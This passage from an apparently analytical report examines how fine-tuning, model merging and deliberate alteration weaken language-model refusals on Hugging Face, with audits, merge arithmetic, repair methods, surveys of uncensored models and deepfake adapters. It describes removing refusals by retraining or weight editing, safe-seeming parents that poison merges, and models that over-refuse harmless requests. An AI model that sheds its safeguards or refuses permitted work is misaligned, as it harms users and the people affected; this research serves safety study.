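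The audits are also small. Their main samples total 23 fine-tunes, from a hub with more than 190,000 on record. One sample was weighted towards popular models and the other towards well-documented ones, and only Han and Takahashi's supplementary tests included models with more than 8 billion parameters. The experiments cover many more models, but these come from a few dozen parents and datasets, often with several copies that differ only in their random seed. The audits and experiments therefore don't give a reliable estimate of the share of hobbyist models that are less safe than their parents.

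The internal signals that worked well in the experiments may be less useful on the hub. Han and Takahashi measured how far the internal direction associated with refusal had turned in each of their fine-tunes. The results ranged from almost no change to a nearly complete turn away from the parent's direction, but the size of the turn was only weakly related to how much worse the model had become overall. They used a different measurement from Cao and colleagues and a much more varied set of models, so the two sets of results don't contradict each other, but inspecting a model's weights can't yet replace a safety test.

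Refusal rates usually count a useless answer to a harmful request the same as a dangerous one. When Fraser and colleagues asked for insults to use at a family dinner, the Llama fine-tune produced a harmless remark about the economy and the Mistral fine-tune produced a list of abuse. The judge counted both as compliance. Refusal rates also don't measure whether a model gives bad medical advice, insults people who ask ordinary questions or treats social groups differently. Taraghi and colleagues tested how models treat social groups and found that fine-tunes that became safer did not reliably become fairer.

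### Needless refusals and safer fine-tunes

Fine-tuning can also remove refusals that were unnecessary. Official models sometimes refuse harmless requests, such as a question about how to kill a computer process, because they resemble harmful ones. Han and Takahashi tested for these needless refusals separately. A Llama fine-tune for coding lost 3 points on safety but improved by nearly 13 on needless refusals. Many of its users would probably accept that tradeoff, and a refusal rate based only on harmful requests would not have shown the improvement.

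Fine-tuning can also raise safety scores. A Qwen fine-tune for calling software functions gained 18 points on safety but did 30 points worse on needless refusals, so it had mostly become less willing to answer anything. Hawkins and colleagues suspect something similar of their Qwen3 0.6B fine-tunes, which complied with fewer harmful requests but also fewer ordinary ones. Other improvements seem genuine. Vikhr-Instruct, a fine-tune of Llama 3.2 1B, gained 6 points on safety and 12 on cyber misuse with almost no change in needless refusals, though it lost 5 points of general ability.

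### Repairing a fine-tune

The simplest fix is to include some refusals in the training data. Nikkumbh and colleagues added five copies each of 47 of Tiny Aya's own refusals to their harmless examples, and compared this with SafeGrad, which adjusts training steps that conflict with the refusals. SafeGrad reduced the rise in harmful Korean answers from 12.7 points to 4.4, by the classifier's measure, with no detectable increase in needless refusals in English. Adding the copies reduced the rise further, but the model then refused more harmless requests. Ines could try adding refusals in an afternoon, but she would need to test for both harmful answers and needless refusals.

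Role-play models can also keep more of their refusals. Zhao and colleagues developed a method that finds the training examples most likely to weaken safety for a particular character, then limits how far the model's behaviour on them can shift from the original. Across ten characters, Llama 3 8B refused 95% of harmful requests before fine-tuning, 73% after ordinary fine-tuning and 87% after fine-tuning with this method. Role-play scores were about the same with both methods, so the main drawback for makers would be the extra work.

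People who download a finished model usually can't retrain it because they don't have the data. *You Snooze, You Lose* (2026) proposes a program that rewrites a finished adapter to restore safe behaviour without the original training data. Each base model needs its own trained version of the program. The program estimates how the adapter would have turned out if its maker had included safety examples, so it is meant to work even on adapters for raw base models, which have no refusals to restore.

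Han and Takahashi offer a small patch instead. They calculate it once from an official instruct model, and anyone can add it to that model's fine-tunes without further training. In the Llama group, it raised safety by an average of 8.5 points, more than the 4.9 points the fine-tunes had lost. Averaged across safety, cyber misuse, needless refusals and general ability, it recovered about 55% of the loss in the Llama group and 36% in the Qwen group. With Qwen, safety gains came with a greater increase in needless refusals and a greater loss of ability.

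The researchers built and tested the patch on separate prompts from the same benchmarks, so it may work less well on other requests. They also don't claim that it withstands attacks adapted to it. Each patch works for only one parent model, so the user has to know which model the fine-tune was made from, and the hub's tags often omit that.

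## Experiments on merging: ability and safety

Merging involves no training, so it uses no data that could weaken a model's refusals. But a merge can inherit a weakness from any of its parents, or lose a safeguard that only one of them had.

### How a merge combines changes

Most merging methods work on the changes that fine-tuning made, rather than on whole models. He, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *MergeBench*, define a task vector as a fine-tune's weights minus those of the model it started from:

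task vector = fine-tuned weights − base weights

The "base" here is the parents' common starting point, which can be a raw base model or an instruct model. A merge of models A and B is this starting point plus a weighted sum of their task vectors:

merge = base weights + a × (task vector of A) + b × (task vector of B)

For example, a single weight might be 1.0 in the starting point, 1.4 in A and 0.8 in B. The changes are then +0.4 and −0.2. If a and b are both ½, the merged weight is 1.0 + 0.2 − 0.1 = 1.1, the average of 1.4 and 0.8. If both are 1, the merged weight is 1.2.

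In both cases the opposite changes partly cancel out. TIES, a method from 2023, is meant to prevent this. It first trims each task vector by setting all but the largest changes to zero. For each weight, it then adds up the remaining changes and discards any whose sign is opposite to the total's. Finally, it averages the changes that are left. If both changes in the example survive the trimming, their total is +0.2, so TIES discards B's change and the merged weight is 1.4.

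*Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) introduced DARE, which drops a random share p of the changes by setting them to zero and divides the rest by 1 − p. With p = ½, A's change of +0.4 becomes either 0 or +0.8, so it is still +0.4 on average. The errors in single weights mostly cancel out because each signal inside the model depends on thousands of weights. The researchers could drop 90% of the changes, and sometimes 99%, with little loss of performance, leaving far fewer changes to conflict in a merge. DARE works only when the changes are small. Fine-tuning usually moved a weight by less than 0.002, but further pre-training could move it by about 0.03, which was too much for DARE.

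None of these methods distinguishes changes that affect safety from other changes. Suppose A's +0.4 came from training that taught it to refuse dangerous requests. Averaging leaves the weight only 0.1 above its starting value, while TIES keeps the whole change. TIES would also keep the whole change if the +0.4 came from training that removed A's refusals. Refusals depend on many weights, and the same arithmetic applies to each of them.

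Merging is less likely to weaken safeguards that were already in the parents' shared base model. Suppose the laboratory's safety training had raised a weight from 0.5 to 1.0 before anyone fine-tuned the model. Both parents would inherit that increase, so averaging them would not dilute it.

### How much ability a merge gains

Song and Zheng explain why averaging two related models doesn't normally ruin them. Models fine-tuned from the same starting point tend to stay in the same "basin", a region of possible weights where the loss is low, so the points between them usually have a low loss as well. The average model's loss can exceed the mean loss of its parents by at most

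(L/8) × d²

where d is the distance between the parents' weights and L limits how sharply the loss can curve. Halving the distance therefore cuts the possible damage to a quarter. This doesn't explain why a merge would beat its parents. One plausible reason is that each fine-tune picks up errors of its own along with useful changes, and unrelated errors partly cancel out.

Merging models from the hub brings small gains. In *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) took four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion weights and 12 public fine-tunes of each. They merged random sets of these fine-tunes and ran 16 standard tests on the results. Only a quarter of the single fine-tunes beat their base model, and on average they scored 1.1 points below it. Merges of two fine-tunes beat the base about half the time, and merges of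 six or more always did when combined by a plain weighted sum. Merges of all 12 beat the base by 1.0 point on average.

The more elaborate methods did worse. TIES gained only 0.1 points with all 12 fine-tunes, but the researchers had kept only the largest 10% of changes and scaled those to a tenth of their size, so the merges could hardly differ from the base. Their version of TIES also divides by the total number of parents in the last step, which would give 1.2 instead of 1.4 in the example above.

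Hitit and colleagues also report that merges usually beat the best single fine-tune, but their figures are inconsistent. They give the best Qwen3 4B fine-tune a score of 54.5%, below the base model's 55.3%, but also report that a quarter of the fine-tunes beat the base. Their comparison of merges with the base models is more reliable.

Merging works better when each parent has a different skill. From each of eight Llama and Gemma models, He and colleagues trained specialists in maths, coding, following instructions, working in several languages and safety, then merged each model's specialists. The best merges of small base models kept up to about 80% of the specialists' performance, and merges of 8B and 9B models kept over 90%. Training one model on all the data usually gave better results on the five skills, but the merges forgot less of what the original model knew. These figures average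 all five skills, so they don't show how well the merged models kept refusing harmful requests.

The merging method can matter more than the choice of parent models. Hu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Model Kinship for Merging Large Language Models*, merged the same three Mistral fine-tunes in several ways. A simple weighted sum scored 68.5% on the maths test GSM8K, while TIES with similar settings scored 8.8%. The two merges scored almost the same on Winogrande, the test of ambiguous words, so a hobbyist who checked only that test would have missed the loss of maths ability.

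### Model kinship and fading gains

Merges have the same structure as their parents, so people can merge them again. Hub users repeated this for many generations, and some of the resulting models reached the top of the Open LLM Leaderboard. Hu, Yao and colleagues followed two chains of Mistral 7B merges that led to the high-ranking model YamshadowExperiment28-7B. In both chains, scores rose quickly at first and then levelled off.

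To explain this, the researchers measured what they call model kinship, the similarity between two models' task vectors. On one of their measures, the correlation coefficient, a value near 1 means both models have changed in the same way since their common starting point, and a value near 0 means their changes are unrelated. Kinship rose along the chains and levelled off at about the same time as the scores. The best merges were all closely related, so merging them again added little, which the researchers compare to inbreeding.

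The correlation between kinship and the gain from each merge, meaning its score minus its parents' average score, was −0.50 (p = 0.063). For the size of the change, whether a gain or a loss, the correlation was −0.59 (p = 0.023). Merging closely related models therefore tends to change scores little, while merging distant ones tends to produce larger gains or losses. These correlations and p-values imply a sample of only about 15 merges.

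In a controlled experiment, the team started with three Mistral fine-tunes, the best of which averaged 66.3% on three tests. Repeatedly merging the highest scorers raised the best score to 68.7% in the second round, but the third round didn't improve it. When the team instead merged the best model with a less related one, the score reached 69.1%. That small gain over 68.7% could easily be luck, particularly as the team chose the parents by their scores on the same tests.

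Some of the early gains in the community chains may not have been real either. The name of the chains' final model suggests it is related to Experiment26-7b, one of the three leaderboard models whose maths scores Dekoninck and colleagues found to be inflated.

### What happens to refusals

Hammoud and colleagues showed in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment* (2024) that one misaligned parent can make a merged model unsafe even if the other parents are safe. They proposed using safety data to decide how much of each parent to include.

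Merges seem to be much safer when all the parent models refuse harmful requests. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) took five fine-tunes of safety-trained Llama 2 models at each of two sizes and merged every possible pair. On average, the merges complied with 0.0% of the harmful requests in AdvBench, a standard test. Llama 2 nearly always refuses such blunt requests, so the test could have missed a partial weakening of the models' safety training.

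When only one parent refuses, the size of each parent's changes may decide whether the merged model refuses. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) made two fine-tunes of Google's Gemma 3 1B instruct model. They trained one on 262,000 examples to refuse disguised harmful requests, and it refused 88.0% of such requests. They trained the other on about 9,000 examples to rate how harmful a medical request is, and it refused only 0.8% because it gave ratings instead. Equal merges of the two, made by four methods, refused 81% to 85%.

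The refusing parent's changes were four to five times as large as the other parent's and almost unrelated to them in direction, so the two sets hardly cancelled out and the larger one still dominated after averaging. The researchers then trained the refusing parent again on only 9,000 examples. The new version refused 77.0% by itself, and its merges refused between 29% and 69%, depending on the method. Combining DARE with TIES gave the lowest figure, although it had given the highest before.

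This helps reconcile the earlier results. If all the parents inherited their refusals from the same starting point, averaging keeps those refusals, as in the Llama 2 merges. If one parent has lost its refusals, the result depends on the merging method and on how large that parent's changes are compared with the others'. A heavily retrained uncensored model could then make a merge less safe, while a lightly altered one might do little harm. The Gemma experiment supports this explanation but does not prove it, because it tested one small model and one pair of tasks, and the smaller training set made the refusing parent weaker as well as reducing its changes.

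A merge can be unsafe even when its parent models are safe. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) reports that an attacker can prepare a model that behaves safely alone but makes a merge unsafe, with harmful response rates up to 85.4%. Some backdoors also survive merging. A maker therefore needs to test the merge itself, even if every parent has passed a safety test.

### Mixing an instruct model with its base

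Some merges deliberately undo part of a laboratory's post-training. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) merged official instruct models with their base models in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*. Instruct models tend to be overconfident and to give similar answers each time, and adding some of the base model reduced both problems. The best mixes of Gemma 3 12B also scored over four points higher than the instruct model on a hard general-knowledge test. Ines might try such a mix to get more varied prose from her horror model.

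The researchers ran two safety tests across the whole range of mixes. ToxiGen concerns hateful statements, and a higher score is safer. WMDP measures knowledge that could help someone make weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and a lower score is safer. The table also includes Gemma's score for following precise instructions, such as a minimum length.

| Share of instruct model | Gemma 3 12B, ToxiGen | Gemma 3 12B, WMDP | Gemma 3 12B, instructions | Qwen2.5 7B, ToxiGen | Qwen2.5 7B, WMDP |
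|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (base) | 43.2 | 56.2 | 19.4 | 60.3 | 60.8 |
| 50% | 43.3 | 58.8 | 47.5 | 58.5 | 62.1 |
| 90% | 58.2 | 58.3 | 76.2 | 58.1 | 62.1 |
| 100% (instruct) | 86.4 | 56.4 | 77.1 | 82.8 | 58.4 |

Replacing a tenth of the instruct model with the base reduced the ToxiGen score by 28 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen, though Gemma still followed instructions almost as well. In Choudhary and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, halving the refusing parent's changes lowered the refusal rate by at most about seven points. The proportions of a merge are therefore a poor guide to how much of a safeguard survives.

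It is unclear how much the ToxiGen scores show about what these models would write. The researchers describe ToxiGen as a test of toxic output, but they used a common testing program whose standard version of the test asks models to judge whether statements are hateful. The Gemma base model and three of its merges all scored exactly 43.2, as would happen if each model gave the same answer to every question. If the researchers used the standard version, the fall in scores shows that the merges became worse at recognising hate speech, not that they would produce more of it, and neither test measures refusals.

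Hu, Minixhofer and Collier argue that these merges add no new risk because anyone can already download the base model, which they call the "Safety Floor". They consider any mix "inherently at least as safe as the base model alone". The argument is somewhat convincing for deliberate misuse, because a person who wants a model without safeguards can download the base and fine-tune it, or make the same merge in a few minutes.

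However, their own results don't support the claim. All nine Qwen merges scored lower than the base on ToxiGen, by 1.0 to 2.5 points, and all nine Gemma merges scored higher on hazardous knowledge than either parent, exceeding the base by up to 2.6 points. The differences are small and some may be due to chance, but a merge that improves general knowledge could well increase hazardous knowledge too.

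A model's usefulness also affects its risk. The Gemma base model followed 19% of the test's instructions, while the mix with 90% instruct followed 76%. If that mix had also lost many of its refusals, it would be more useful to a careless or malicious person than the base. The comparison with the base matters little to someone who downloads the merge as a chatbot and expects it to behave like the official one. Testing the risk would require giving the same harmful requests to the base, the instruct model and each mix, then judging how often they refused and how useful their answers were.

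### Merging as a repair

Merging can also restore safety that fine-tuning has weakened. The simplest method is to merge the fine-tune with the model it came from. In the earlier example, averaging model A with its starting point would halve the change from fine-tuning, moving the weight from 1.4 back to 1.2. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025) reports that this method reduced the loss of safety across several models and tasks while still improving performance on the new task. The method requires no safety data, which hobbyists seldom have.

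Mixing a fine-tune with the model it was built on can restore refusals only if that earlier model is safer. Mixing an instruct model with its raw base, for example, can remove refusals. Ines's repair would therefore fail if she had built on an uncensored fine-tune. If she had used an official instruct model, she could make mixes with 25%, 50% and 75% of her fine-tune and test each for both refusals and storytelling.

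Another approach is to combine a specialist model's task vector with one from safety training. Thakkar et al. (2024) tested this on Llama 3 models for medicine and finance in *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors to Achieve Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-Offs in LLMs*. Safety improved substantially, with little or no loss of specialist ability.

Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, trained separate models to be helpful, honest and harmless, then merged them. Their merging method did 2% to 5% better than training one model on a mixture of the data, and 1% to 3% better than earlier merging methods. For a hobbyist who already has the models, merging also takes far less compute than retraining.

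Adding a strong safety model to a merge can make the result less useful. In the experiment by Choudhary and colleagues, the original Gemma model answered 92.9% of harmless requests, but the merges answered only 73% to 81%. When rating medical risks, the specialist parent was right 77% of the time, but the best merge was right only 13% of the time, worse than guessing among the four ratings.

### Merges on the hub

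Most of these experiments merged a few models whose origin and training the researchers knew. Merges on the hub use the same arithmetic, and often the same software, but their ancestry can be much longer and less certain. Some leaderboard models took more than 20 steps to make. Tamura and colleagues studied 143 models from the Qwen2.5 7B family, some of them made through repeated merges, and could not establish the full ancestry of all of them.

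He and colleagues considered using models from the hub but decided to train their own, partly because hub models vary so much in quality and documentation. Some also don't combine well. In earlier research, for example, merging Meta's Code Llama with Llama 2 Chat caused a significant loss of ability, although both descend from Llama 2.

Researchers can sometimes recover a merge's recipe from its weights. In *modelDNA*, Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) compared a small sample of a merge's weights with those at the same positions in possible parents, then calculated the proportions of each parent that fit best. For Monarch-7B, a merge of three Mistral fine-tunes, their estimates were within about one percentage point of the shares its maker had published (36%, 34% and 30%).

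The method needs a list of possible parents, so it can't identify an ancestor missing from that list. When the pair tested Monarch's descendant AlphaMonarch-7B against its more distant ancestors and left out Monarch, the program gave one grandparent a share of 44%. That figure reflected shared ancestry rather than an actual merge recipe. A complete list may be difficult to draw up because so many parents are unrecorded on the hub.

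The number of parents can also overstate the variety in a merge. Bin Adil and Aamir found that two of Monarch's three parents had nearly identical task vectors, with a correlation of 0.987. Those two make up 64% to 70% of the merge, depending on which two they are. A fault they shared would therefore have about twice the influence of a fault in one of three separate parents.

This affects how quickly a bad ancestor's influence fades. Suppose an uncensored model makes up half of a merge, and each later maker averages the result equally with an unrelated, safe model. After five merges in total, the uncensored model's share is 1/32, or about 3%. But if a maker averages two models that each get a quarter of their weights from it, its share stays at a quarter. The kinship study suggests that the second pattern is common among successful merges, because their makers end up combining close relatives.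 With TIES, the larger changes can also pass through a merge undiluted.

Merging more models can make the result better or worse. In tests by Hitit and colleagues, the merged model's general ability improved as they added more fine-tunes. Yang and colleagues merged between 3 and 12 models trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. As the number grew, stray changes built up and made the merges worse unless the team filtered out those changes. Both teams combined their models in a single step, whereas hobbyists often merge a few at a time over many generations.

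None of these experiments tracked refusals along a real chain of community merges. Hu, Yao and colleagues followed such chains but measured only ability. Where the models are still on the hub, researchers could send the same harmful requests to each generation to see whether refusals fade gradually, disappear when a particular parent is merged in, or persist through the last one.

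## Surveys of models altered on purpose

Some makers deliberately stop a model from refusing requests. They can do this cheaply by retraining the model or editing its weights, and many advertise the result in the model's name or tags. Researchers have used these labels to search Hugging Face for uncensored models. Three surveys from 2025 and 2026 found totals ranging from about 8,600 to 12,400 repositories, more than half of them compressed copies.

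### Makers and copiers

The most recent survey, 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), covers January 2024 to early March 2026. 10a Labs, a security research company, found 17,727 repositories by searching the hub for 55 terms, some of them Chinese or Japanese, and adding everything from 15 accounts already known for uncensored models. OpenAI's GPT-5 then sorted the repositories and rejected 30% as irrelevant. The remaining 12,360 were 3,471 original uncensored models, 8,164 compressed copies, 547 merges and 178 datasets. Their total equals about 0.5% of the number of models on the hub at the time.

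Many accounts publish originals, but a few make most of the copies. At least 1,055 accounts had published an original, and 61% of them had published only one. At least 1,011 accounts had published copies, but three of them made 52% of the total. The largest made 36%, and the third-largest is, by its own description, part of the same team, so that team made about 40%. Only 24% of the accounts that published originals also published copies.

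The largest copier takes public requests, and its request page has about 3,000 discussions. A user can ask for a version of a model that can run on a home computer, and the model's maker doesn't have to be involved.

10a Labs also estimates that uncensored models make up 80% of the largest copier's output and 6% of the third-largest's. These estimates look too high. The third-largest account had 364 uncensored copies among more than 26,000 models, or 1.4%. 10a Labs may have divided by the number of repositories its search found rather than by everything the account had published. If so, the largest account may also be one that copies models of all kinds.

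Production of originals rose from about 89 a month in the 22 months before November 2025 to about 338 a month afterwards, and the number of makers grew from roughly 640 to 1,055. Models made with a new automated tool first appeared that November. With the tool, a single command could do work that had required specialist knowledge.

The tool probably explains only part of the increase. It accounted for 54% of new originals in early 2026, or about 180 a month at the new rate. That leaves about 155 a month, still well above the earlier average. Some of those may also have been made with the tool, since nothing indicates how 21% of the originals in the survey were altered.

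### Why copies outlast the original

There are about 2.4 compressed copies for every original. Each copy works without the original and belongs to a different account, so deleting the original leaves the copies online. People who have already downloaded the model also keep their files. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of uncensored models in cybercrime, found a third of its 11,598 models on at least one of five other hubs as well.

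The number of copies per original varied widely between makers. Other accounts had made about 1,800 copies of one maker's 192 originals, an average of more than nine each. Everyone else's originals averaged about 1.9 copies. The survey doesn't report how many originals had no copies, and those could still become hard to find if deleted.

10a Labs argues that acting against the few large copiers would reduce availability more than acting against makers. The second-largest copier's account disappeared from Hugging Face after the survey, along with its 936 copies. 10a Labs states that these models are still available elsewhere but reports no new search for them. Counting how many remain would help test its argument by showing how much removing a large copier reduces availability.

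*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) estimates that compressed models receive only 10% of downloads of uncensored models, which makes copies seem much less important. That figure is probably much too low. The paper treats a model as uncompressed if its listing doesn't state a precision, so it probably missed many copies. It also attributes 21.5% of downloads to a single account, which 10a Labs identifies as the largest maker of compressed copies.

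### How reliable the counts are

| | Lin and colleagues | Sokhansanj | 10a Labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collected up to | July 2025 | September 2025 | March 2026 |
| Repositories counted | 11,598 | 8,608 | 12,360 |
| How chosen | Searches, then a program that used links between models | Keywords and filters for model type | Searches, then GPT-5 |
| Uncensored models tested | 84 | 20 | None reported |

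The totals don't show a trend, because each survey counted something different.

Sokhansanj's search terms included "roleplay", "unlock" and "freed" as well as "uncensored". A role-play model may still have all its refusals, or may have lost some by accident. If Ines tagged her horror narrator "roleplay", it could be in the count even though she had never tried to remove a refusal. Sokhansanj tested 20 models, but 18 had "abliterated" or "uncensored" in their names, so the results can't show how many of the role-play models were uncensored.

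Keyword searches also miss uncensored models whose makers don't use the expected words. Lin and colleagues measured both kinds of error on 2,436 models they had already labelled. Keywords alone classified 74% of these correctly, compared with 99% for the team's own program, which also uses a model's parents and training data.

The program probably does worse on less obvious cases. The team took its examples of uncensored models from a directory of such models or from models tagged "uncensored", and its other examples from official organisations that described their safety training. A fine-tune with a vague description and no recorded parent is much harder to classify.

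Lin and colleagues also count models that never had safeguards, so some of their "uncensored" models are official releases. The most downloaded is the base version of Mistral 7B, with 20 million downloads. Seven official releases from Mistral and the non-profit research group EleutherAI account for about 40% of all downloads in the study, so the download total is a poor measure of demand for deliberately altered models.

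10a Labs has the most useful definition because it counts a model as an original only if someone intentionally changed its safety behaviour. But GPT-5 classified each repository only once, and nobody checked a sample by hand. If a tenth of the repositories it accepted were mistakes, the true total would be about 1,200 lower, before adding any it had wrongly rejected. The survey is good evidence that makers have published thousands of uncensored originals, but the figure of 3,471 is much less certain.

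Researchers have also made errors when summarizing and citing findings. Sokhansanj found that the top five accounts received 60.6% of downloads, but the paper's abstract attributes this share to the top 5% of accounts, which would be about 65 accounts. 10a Labs then applies the figure to uploads instead of downloads, reporting that the top 5% of producers account for 60% of the uncensored models.

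### What people build with them

10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub that use or recommend an uncensored model. General chatbots made up 37%, and cybersecurity tools and document-processing programs made up 16% each. New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. Most of this growth came before the automated tool appeared. 10a Labs attributes the growth to Ollama, which makes models easy to install and which 43% of the applications mention in their instructions.

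The survey classed 411 applications, or 25%, as explicitly malicious. The category covers hacking, fraud and malware, as well as any content that specifically exploits the absence of safeguards. The surveyed applications included 257 cybersecurity tools and nine malware generators. Even if all of these were malicious, at least 145 of the 411 would be neither cybersecurity tools nor malware generators.

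Lin and colleagues reported a much lower figure, 6%. Two security professionals reviewed 229 GitHub applications by hand and considered 14 malicious. All 14 were for sexual role-play or storytelling, and most of the rest seemed to have harmless purposes. The two studies differ in what they count as malicious as well as in how common they found it to be, so the 25% figure is not a reliable estimate of criminal use.

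More direct evidence of criminal interest comes from Lin and colleagues, who collected 16,106 listings from three underground forums and found 32 that involved uncensored models. Some advertised services for writing malware, and others explained how to build a free alternative to a paid criminal chatbot. They also identified 52 commercial or free websites that ran on uncensored models. Ten offered help with hacking or malicious code, and 37 offered sexual role-play.

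Makers' descriptions show a similar pattern. About 30% of the models in the study advertised sexual role-play and 20% sexual storytelling, compared with 3.6% for offensive cybersecurity. A press article, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), reports that the hub had more than 6,500 models with tags such as "uncensored" in July 2026, and introduces them as models that could let almost anyone launch a cyberattack. The figure is based on tags and does not measure whether the models can hack. Many of them are probably small role-play models that would be of little use to an attacker, although the article also describes several that their makers advertise for cyberattacks.

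None of these studies measures how many people use the applications. The 1,643 applications in the 10a Labs survey averaged about seven GitHub stars, which suggests that many are small personal projects. But criminals have no reason to star the tools they use, and one effective malware service could do more damage than hundreds of unused chatbots.

### What alteration changes

Lin and colleagues tested 12 uncensored models made by each of four methods, along with their parent models. They gave each model 55 harmful requests and counted an answer as a refusal if it contained any of 227 phrases typical of refusals.

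| Method | Parents: requests not refused | Derivatives: requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 20.6% | 77.6% |
| Editing weights | 12.5% | 68.0% |
| Merging | 62.5% | 65.8% |
| Compression | 71.9% | 68.1% |

Retraining and editing removed most of the refusals. The merged and compressed models were mostly made from models that were already uncensored, and they stayed that way. A compressed copy is therefore likely to be about as permissive as the model it came from.

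In Sokhansanj's tests, 20 altered models complied with 80.0% of unsafe requests, compared with 19.2% for five official models. These five weren't the parents of all 20, so part of the gap may come from differences between model families. The requests also vary a lot in how dangerous they are. One is for a phishing script aimed at elderly people, while another is for a poem praising Tibetan independence or Taiwan's sovereignty, which breaks Chinese rules on AI content but which few people elsewhere would call unsafe. The largest increase was in compliance with harmful instructions, such as those for fraud, which rose from about zero to more than 75%.

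Removing refusals becomes more dangerous as models become more capable. The Chinese laboratory Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find security flaws. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the model scored 84.5% on a test of finding known flaws, and Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards. The journalists Baptista and Chen report that these safeguards included screening requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to reject malicious tasks. Only the training is part of the weights, so anyone who runs the model at home can leave out the screening and monitoring.

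Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 in September 2026. Stokel-Walker reports that the model produced working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, it complied with every harmful request after the researchers removed its safeguards. Those tests measured willingness rather than ability, so they don't show that the altered version kept all of the original's hacking skill. The maker of one altered GLM-5.3 on the hub claims, based on their own tests, that it still refuses 7.5% of harmful requests.

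It is less clear how much general ability uncensored models lose. Sokhansanj concludes that they perform about as well as the originals on ordinary tasks, but tested them only on unsafe requests. The evidence for this conclusion is that only 2.6% of their answers were nonsense and 0.6% were errors, while the official models produced neither. A model could become much worse at maths and still write fluent answers.

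Other tests suggest that the loss varies. The Llama model without refusals in Han and Takahashi's audit lost general ability, while an uncensored model was the best at coding in Kahana and colleagues' Qwen 7B tree. Answering this properly would require ordinary ability tests on a large sample of uncensored models and their exact parents.

### Image models of real people

With image generators, the main concern is adapters made to depict a particular person. Anyone with such an adapter and a suitable generator can make pictures of that person, including sexual ones.

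*Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) found almost 35,000 downloadable models of identifiable people, mostly on Civitai. They had almost 15 million downloads, an average of about 430 each, and 96% of them depicted women. The researchers relied on names, descriptions and tags and did not run the models. Many descriptions showed an intention to make sexual images without consent, but the total also includes models that may have had other purposes.

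These adapters also remain available after a hub removes them. After Civitai banned models of real people under pressure from payment processors, users uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. That figure includes only models that had previously been on Civitai, not those uploaded directly to Hugging Face.

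In June 2026, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reported on tools for making fake nudes of named political figures, including sitting members of Congress and a senior judge. Transformer's earlier article *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* described dozens of models made to produce pornographic images of female celebrities. The models' purpose was explicit in their names or descriptions, so they are stronger evidence of intent than a general count, but they don't show how common such models are.

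Several widely quoted figures from July 2026 come from one investigation by AI Forensics, a European non-profit. The investigation, *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), examined Spaces, which are demos on Hugging Face that let people run a model in their browser. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) repeated two of the figures accurately enough but described the method only briefly. A summary of *Hugging Face Reportedly Plagued With AI Models Generating Adult Deepfakes* (Moon, 2026) turned one into a claim about most of the hub. A US senator quoted another in a letter to Hugging Face that the Joint Economic Committee (2026) published.

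| Figure as reported | What the investigation measured |
|---|---|
| 7 of 9 top image tools would undress a woman (Stan) | One plain request and one AI-generated photo, tried on the nine models behind the most prominent image-editing demos |
| "The majority of its models" would make such images (Moon) | The same nine models, on a hub with more than 2.9 million |
| Only 3% had any moderation (Stan) | The share of popular demos whose code checked the finished image or video, as judged by a language model that read the code |
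| Nearly 7% of sexual requests involved a minor (Joint Economic Committee) | 6.7% of the sexual requests sent to the researchers' own demos in a week, or about 50 requests |

For the last figure, the researchers set up image-editing demos that recorded each request and returned an error message instead of a picture. In a week they collected 1,081 different requests, which they classified with a language model. The model labelled 73% as sexual, and 83% of those, about 650, were requests to undress or sexualise the person in the photo.

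Bouchaud and Semenzin consider 73% a lower bound, because nothing about their demos suggested sexual use. But it could be too high as a share of users. Everyone received an error message, so some people probably tried again with different wording. The researchers removed duplicates, but reworded requests could still count separately.

The investigation is strong evidence that people try to use public demos for this kind of abuse and that most demos do little to stop them. It is much weaker evidence about hobbyist adapters, because it tested whatever models the popular demos used, which may have included official releases.

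### The case for unrestricted models

Makers of uncensored models argue that a tool should do what its owner asks. The developer of the automated tool for removing refusals calls safety training "censorship" and told Stokel-Walker that removing it "turns a model into an answering machine". On this view, the person who acts on an answer is responsible for any harm, just as a writer is responsible for what they type into a word processor.

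Many users have a more practical problem with official models, which may refuse to describe a murder in a horror story, explain how a drug overdose affects the body or examine a piece of malware. They may have good reasons for asking but no way to prove them to the model. Lin and colleagues found 390 uncensored models for medical advice or anatomy and 413 for offensive cybersecurity. Professionals in both fields regularly need information that could also be misused.

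Users may also object to the values behind a refusal. A person in Taiwan who uses a Chinese model has good reason to want one that will discuss the island's status freely. One of the most liked models in the study by Lin and colleagues is r1-1776, which the American company Perplexity made from DeepSeek's R1 to answer questions on subjects censored in China. Few people in the West would say this made the model less safe, but a survey of uncensored models can count it alongside one made for writing malware.

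Sexual fiction is another large part of the demand. Adults who want to write it privately on their own computers can reasonably ask why a laboratory should decide what they may read. Bouchaud and Semenzin share some of this view and state that they take no position against erotic content as such. They object to sexual images of real people who haven't agreed to them. The argument from adult autonomy doesn't cover those images, because the person depicted has the most at stake.

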